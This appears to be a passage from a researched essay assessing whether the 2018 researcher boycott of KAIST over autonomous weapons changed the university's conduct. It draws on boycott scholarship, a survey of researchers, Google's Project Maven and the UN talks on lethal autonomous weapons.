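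Swarms make human control difficult because one operator can approve a shot by one drone but cannot separately consider what each of fifty drones is doing at the same moment. The operator has to command the group, perhaps by giving it an area or a type of target, and software then assigns each drone its task. Whether the operator keeps meaningful control depends on how specific the order is and whether there is time to withdraw it. Missile interception may leave no time for a human decision, but a machine that shoots down missiles poses much less danger to human life than one that targets people, and many critics of autonomous weapons would treat the two differently.

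Lee Kwanghyung, who had since become KAIST's president, said that swarm systems would "simultaneously achieve combat efficiency and cost reduction". The reported statement did not mention human control, but little can fairly be inferred from a short quotation in a business announcement, and KAIST may well require an operator's approval in every project. The published descriptions do not prove that KAIST broke its pledge, but they conflict with the signatories' hopes because combat is the stated purpose of some of the research.

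KAIST's latest project is still only a plan. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs, and *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that KAIST will support another in Daejeon. That hub will specialise in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Such a system could order spare parts or help plan an air strike, and Jhoo does not report which tasks the ministry intends. The plan therefore does not yet break the pledge or clearly conflict with the signatories' hopes. The ministry has assigned automated target recognition to a different hub, in southern Seoul, but it also intends to expand joint research across all five.

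### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

No public source shows that KAIST has either broken or kept its pledge, and much of the difficulty in judging this comes from the wording. In a note above their letter, Walsh and colleagues recorded that KAIST's president had affirmed the university "would not develop autonomous weapons". In Jun's much looser 2018 account, the researchers wanted an assurance that the weapons KAIST developed with Hanwha would have meaningful human control. Only Jun's version could allow a swarm that attacks by itself under an operator's supervision.

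Governments have not provided a definition that could decide between these readings. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that in September 2026, diplomats in Geneva removed a draft UN text's requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. The article relays a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, who said the United States and Russia led the effort. Even eight years after the pledge, someone who wanted to hold KAIST to an international standard would have struggled to find one.

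Even with a definition, outsiders would need facts about the projects to judge them. For the unmanned boats, for example, they would need to know whether KAIST's software produces a course, a list of suspected targets or a command to fire. They would also need to know who has to act before a weapon fires, and how long that person has. The contracts that might contain this information are not public, and press announcements seldom include such detail. KAIST's researchers may not know all of it themselves if a company or the military joins their software to a weapon after their part is finished.

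The signatories had appointed nobody to check whether KAIST kept its pledge. Neither the page for the boycott letter nor the news reports on KAIST's later defence projects mention Walsh, Russell or anyone else monitoring the university. Walsh did visit in June 2018, and he or others may have made private enquiries. KAIST may also have turned down a proposed weapons project because of the pledge without saying so, since universities rarely announce the contracts they refuse. The growth of its defence work shows only that the pledge did not stop KAIST from doing military research, which Shin had never promised to give up.

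### The UN talks eight years later

Walsh had also hoped that the boycott would add urgency to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the CCW's 128 member states still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Neither account connects the result with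 the KAIST boycott. The consensus rule is enough to explain how a few governments could delay the rest.

*AI 살상 드론 이미 전장 누비는데…국제 규제 협상은 끝내 결렬* (이, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. It also describes an August 2026 New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that selected its own target and attacked it at a petrol station in south-eastern Ukraine, killing three civilians.

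## Evidence on whether such boycotts change institutions

### What scholars have made of the KAIST case

Independent researchers have paid little attention to the KAIST boycott, and a Korean-language search found no assessment of it by South Korean scholars. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is the most useful academic treatment. It covers six years of campaigning by AI researchers and technology workers and gives the boycott one paragraph.

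Belfield classes the boycott as "intra-community organising", in which researchers pressure other researchers, and treats it separately from employees' protests against their own companies. He writes that KAIST "soon clarified" that it would not work on autonomous weapons, which it could have done without changing any plans. His conclusion goes further, counting autonomous weapons among the issues on which AI researchers had "clear successes". But his only cited source for the KAIST episode is the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, so he adds no independent evidence about the centre.

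His paper is more helpful on why such campaigns might work. One of his two explanations is that AI researchers form an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. The nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are an earlier example. Such experts tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people making decisions, and when they are more united than their opponents.

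This fits the KAIST boycott fairly well. Thousands of researchers had already signed the 2015 letter, so Walsh did not have to persuade his recruits that autonomous weapons were wrong. Governments were still arguing about definitions. However, nobody from South Korea, where unity mattered most, signed the boycott letter.

Belfield's other explanation is bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree while avoiding harm oneself. AI specialists were scarce when he wrote, so an employer that lost them could not easily replace them. He cites estimates of the world's supply ranging from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

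That explanation fits KAIST less well, because the signatories did not work there. The centre's 25 researchers could have continued their four tasks without visits from foreign professors. In an appendix, Belfield also treats AI researchers as "veto players", whose agreement is necessary before anything can change. The signatories had no veto over the centre. They could withhold only their esteem and their joint projects, which KAIST valued, and they could do so with little loss to themselves.

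Belfield warned that both kinds of influence might fade. Governments were paying to train more AI specialists, so supply could catch up with demand, though he thought demand might grow just as fast. A larger profession might also agree on less, because its members would not all have spent years at the same small conferences. He also thought that supporters of working with militaries could become the more united group. KAIST has since found enough willing researchers for a series of defence centres.

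### When companies give in

Most of the systematic evidence on boycotts concerns companies. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines why some companies concede to boycotts and others do not, using boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms, 53 (37 per cent) conceded, according to a summary from Northwestern University, where King works, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King found that firms gave in more often when newspapers covered the boycott heavily, and that coverage had a stronger effect on firms whose reputation had already declined.

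King's later study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), suggests a lower success rate. It cites past estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a rate of about 25 per cent for the 133 boycotts in King's study. Both rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because both samples exclude boycotts that no national newspaper covered.

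Boycotts do not seem to work mainly by reducing sales. King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because people keep buying out of habit and partly because the boycotters may never have been customers. Animal-welfare activists boycotting a fried-chicken chain, for example, probably did not eat there anyway. But share prices fell by half a per cent on average after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each further day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

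Much of this applies to KAIST, although it has no share price and no customers in the ordinary sense. The university responded only after Times Higher Education had contacted it and the boycott was about to become news. King advises highly regarded companies to concede early, before media attention overwhelms them, and Shin did almost exactly that.

A consumer boycott needs the press to carry its accusations to the people whose opinion the company values. But the KAIST signatories were, or at least represented, the people whose opinion the university valued, so they could probably have damaged its standing somewhat without any press coverage. The corporate studies may therefore understate the leverage that a small group of eminent academics has over a university.

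King measured whether firms conceded, but a firm can concede and later go back on its word. His findings help to explain why Shin issued a statement within hours, but they don't show what KAIST's laboratories did in the following years. By 2017 King was also wondering whether the number of boycotts had made them less effective, and he suggested that targets might do better to "wait it out".

### More announcements of good works

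A boycotted organisation can also try to improve its image without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested how often companies do this, using 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded firms between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases in which each firm advertised its good works, such as charitable donations, environmental programmes or disaster relief, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after.

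McDonnell and King paired each boycotted firm with a large firm that had not faced that boycott, had a similar reputation and had been making a similar number of good-conduct claims. They did this because a rise in claims might only reflect a general fashion for making them. The boycotted firms' average rose from 2.42 claims to 3.37, while the comparison firms' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. Controlling for how many other press releases each firm issued, boycotted firms made good-conduct claims at a rate roughly 58 per cent higher than the comparison firms' trend would predict.

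None of the press releases that firms issued after a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King take this as a sign that firms were trying to distract their audiences rather than answer the accusation. The later announcements were no more likely than earlier ones to involve a donation, and the sums were not significantly larger. Firms made about 12 per cent more claims for each additional newspaper article about the boycott.

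KAIST's ethics subcommittee and its June 2018 forum fit this pattern only in part. Both appeared within three months of the boycott, and neither is known to have affected a defence project. But KAIST answered its accusers directly, which the press releases in the study did not do, and it was interested in AI ethics before the boycott. One university and two events are too few to separate the effect of the boycott from what would have happened anyway, as a comparison across hundreds of firms can.

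The study is also limited to American-listed companies and their press releases, and it does not measure whether the firms' conduct improved. McDonnell and King still take the claims seriously, arguing that such performances are as real as concessions and can change the character of an organisation that keeps giving them.

Change can also come late. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes a 2011 shareholder resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups. The resolution failed, but it won enough votes to get the company's attention. Within two years McDonald's was using paper cups in its American stores, a change that a study ending at the vote would have missed. At KAIST, by contrast, defence work has grown over the eight years since the boycott, though an outsider could easily miss a quiet change in how the university chooses projects.

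### What researchers say they would do

A boycott by researchers is a threat only if enough of them would take part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey.

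Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons. Those who objected were then asked what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Across all respondents, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly.

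These are stated intentions, and saying you would resign is much easier than resigning. The answer also combines resigning with threatening to resign, so the share who expected to leave could be much smaller than 31 per cent. The sample leaned towards academics and towards people with fewer influential papers than the researchers who did not reply. Belfield cites a small British survey of past behaviour, in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. That suggests the threat to resign is real, although the British question covered any harmful product and not just weapons.

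Opposition in the survey also depended heavily on how the work was described. Only 20 per cent strongly opposed research on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6 per cent strongly opposed research on military logistics, which respondents on average very slightly supported. In April 2018, Shin left object tracking out of his description of the centre and listed logistics instead of command systems. Whether or not he intended it, he was now describing research that most of his foreign colleagues would tolerate, rather than research that many of them would resist.

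Zhang and colleagues did not ask about boycotting another university. Refusing to visit KAIST is a much smaller sacrifice for a researcher than giving up a salary, so more people might do it, but it also does less to stop the work.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff used the stronger kind of leverage that same spring, since the company needed their labour. In March 2018 it became public that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used computer vision. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter calling for Google to leave the project.

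In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a commitment not to pursue AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract. Zhang and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the researchers they surveyed supported the decision on Maven and 9 per cent opposed it.

Google's staff won more than the KAIST signatories did, because Google visibly gave up a named contract, while KAIST kept both its contract and its partner. But in February 2025 Google removed the written commitment on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. The removal bore out Belfield's 2020 judgment that the activism had "temporarily paused" the relationship between the US military and technology companies.

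Some of the employees saw the weakness of this method early. In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, they discovered that Google was secretly working on a censored search engine for China. Two of the organisers wrote that staff could not be the only safeguard against bad decisions, and called the effort "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their complaint applies more strongly to KAIST, because the campaigners were outsiders who might not hear about the next project.

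Google's reversal was easy to notice because the company had put its commitment in a standing public document, so reporters could compare the old text with the new. Shin gave his pledge in a statement to the signatories and the press, so KAIST could gradually abandon it without having to revise a public document.

### The boycott of a journal

Another 2018 boycott had far more support than the KAIST boycott and achieved less. Springer Nature was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a statement in which more than 3,000 people refused to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. Machine learning researchers were used to publishing in free outlets, and Belfield cites the boycott as a sign of how strong that shared culture was.

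The journal launched in January 2019 anyway. It needed only a modest number of authors and reviewers from a very large field, so it could find enough despite 3,000 refusals. Meeting the boycott's demand would also have required Springer Nature to give up its planned source of revenue, whereas Shin only had to issue a statement that he said matched existing policy.

The comparison suggests that a boycott shouldn't be judged by its number of signatures or by how quickly the target replies. Fifty-seven people got an answer from KAIST within hours because KAIST cared about their opinion and their demand was easy to meet. If they had demanded that KAIST end its partnership with Hanwha, the boycott might have gone much more like the one against the journal.

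### Whether the pledge cost KAIST anything

Because KAIST could easily meet the demand, the hardest problem in assessing the boycott is determining whether it changed anything. In the statement published by the Future of Life Institute (2018), Shin presented his denial as KAIST's existing position. If he was right, the boycott did not stop any work already under way.

The KAIST president's denial is poor evidence by itself that there was no weapons project, since he would have had good reason to deny one even if he had approved it. The centre's published tasks are better evidence, because none of them was a weapon. KAIST's decision to continue working with Hanwha is also better evidence, because cancelling a weapons project would probably have meant renegotiating with the company, and there is no report that KAIST did so. The boycott most likely changed what KAIST said in April 2018 but not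 the centre's work.

The pledge could still have affected later decisions. A professor asked by a company to write targeting software might have cited it to refuse, or KAIST might have insisted that a contract require an operator's approval. Showing this would require a rejected proposal, a draft contract or testimony from someone involved, and no such evidence has come to light.

Defenders of the boycott can reply that a public commitment is useful even from an institution that already meant to behave well, because its plans or leadership may change and critics can then hold it to its promise. Google's history offers some support for this. Its principles stood for more than six years, and the company had to remove the passage openly when it no longer wanted to be bound by it. But Google's employees and the press were watching the company. Nobody had taken on that role at KAIST, so the university's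 commitment depended almost entirely on its own goodwill.

Another defence is that the boycott warned other universities. Walsh said that Shin's response set a precedent, and Hsu thought the apparent success could inspire future campaigns. A university that quietly dropped a weapons project for fear of a boycott would leave no public trace, so the lack of known examples does not prove there were none. The limited evidence available weighs against this defence. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, list the KAIST letter among earlier protests without claiming that it had any effect. Six years after the boycott, they were still asking universities to adopt clear rules on which military projects are acceptable. They wanted military funding to come with the same ethics training and oversight that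 many universities already require for industry funding.

Universities may also have learned from the boycott to say less about their defence work, which would make the next questionable project harder to find. KAIST drew the boycott by announcing its centre and publishing a list of tasks, and it later removed the announcement.

The remaining defence, from Bengio, is that a boycott educates people even when it fails to change its target. The KAIST boycott drew international coverage just before the UN talks, but it is less clear what readers learned, because the headlines could have left them with opposite beliefs about the university. According to Hsu's headline, the threat had ended a "killer robot" project, while Park's article in the Korea Times was headlined "Despite controversy, KAIST vows to develop 'AI weapons'".

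Governments had already agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, so the boycott did not put them on the diplomatic agenda. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2020–2021 poll in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority supported it. But a single poll taken more than two years after the boycott cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.
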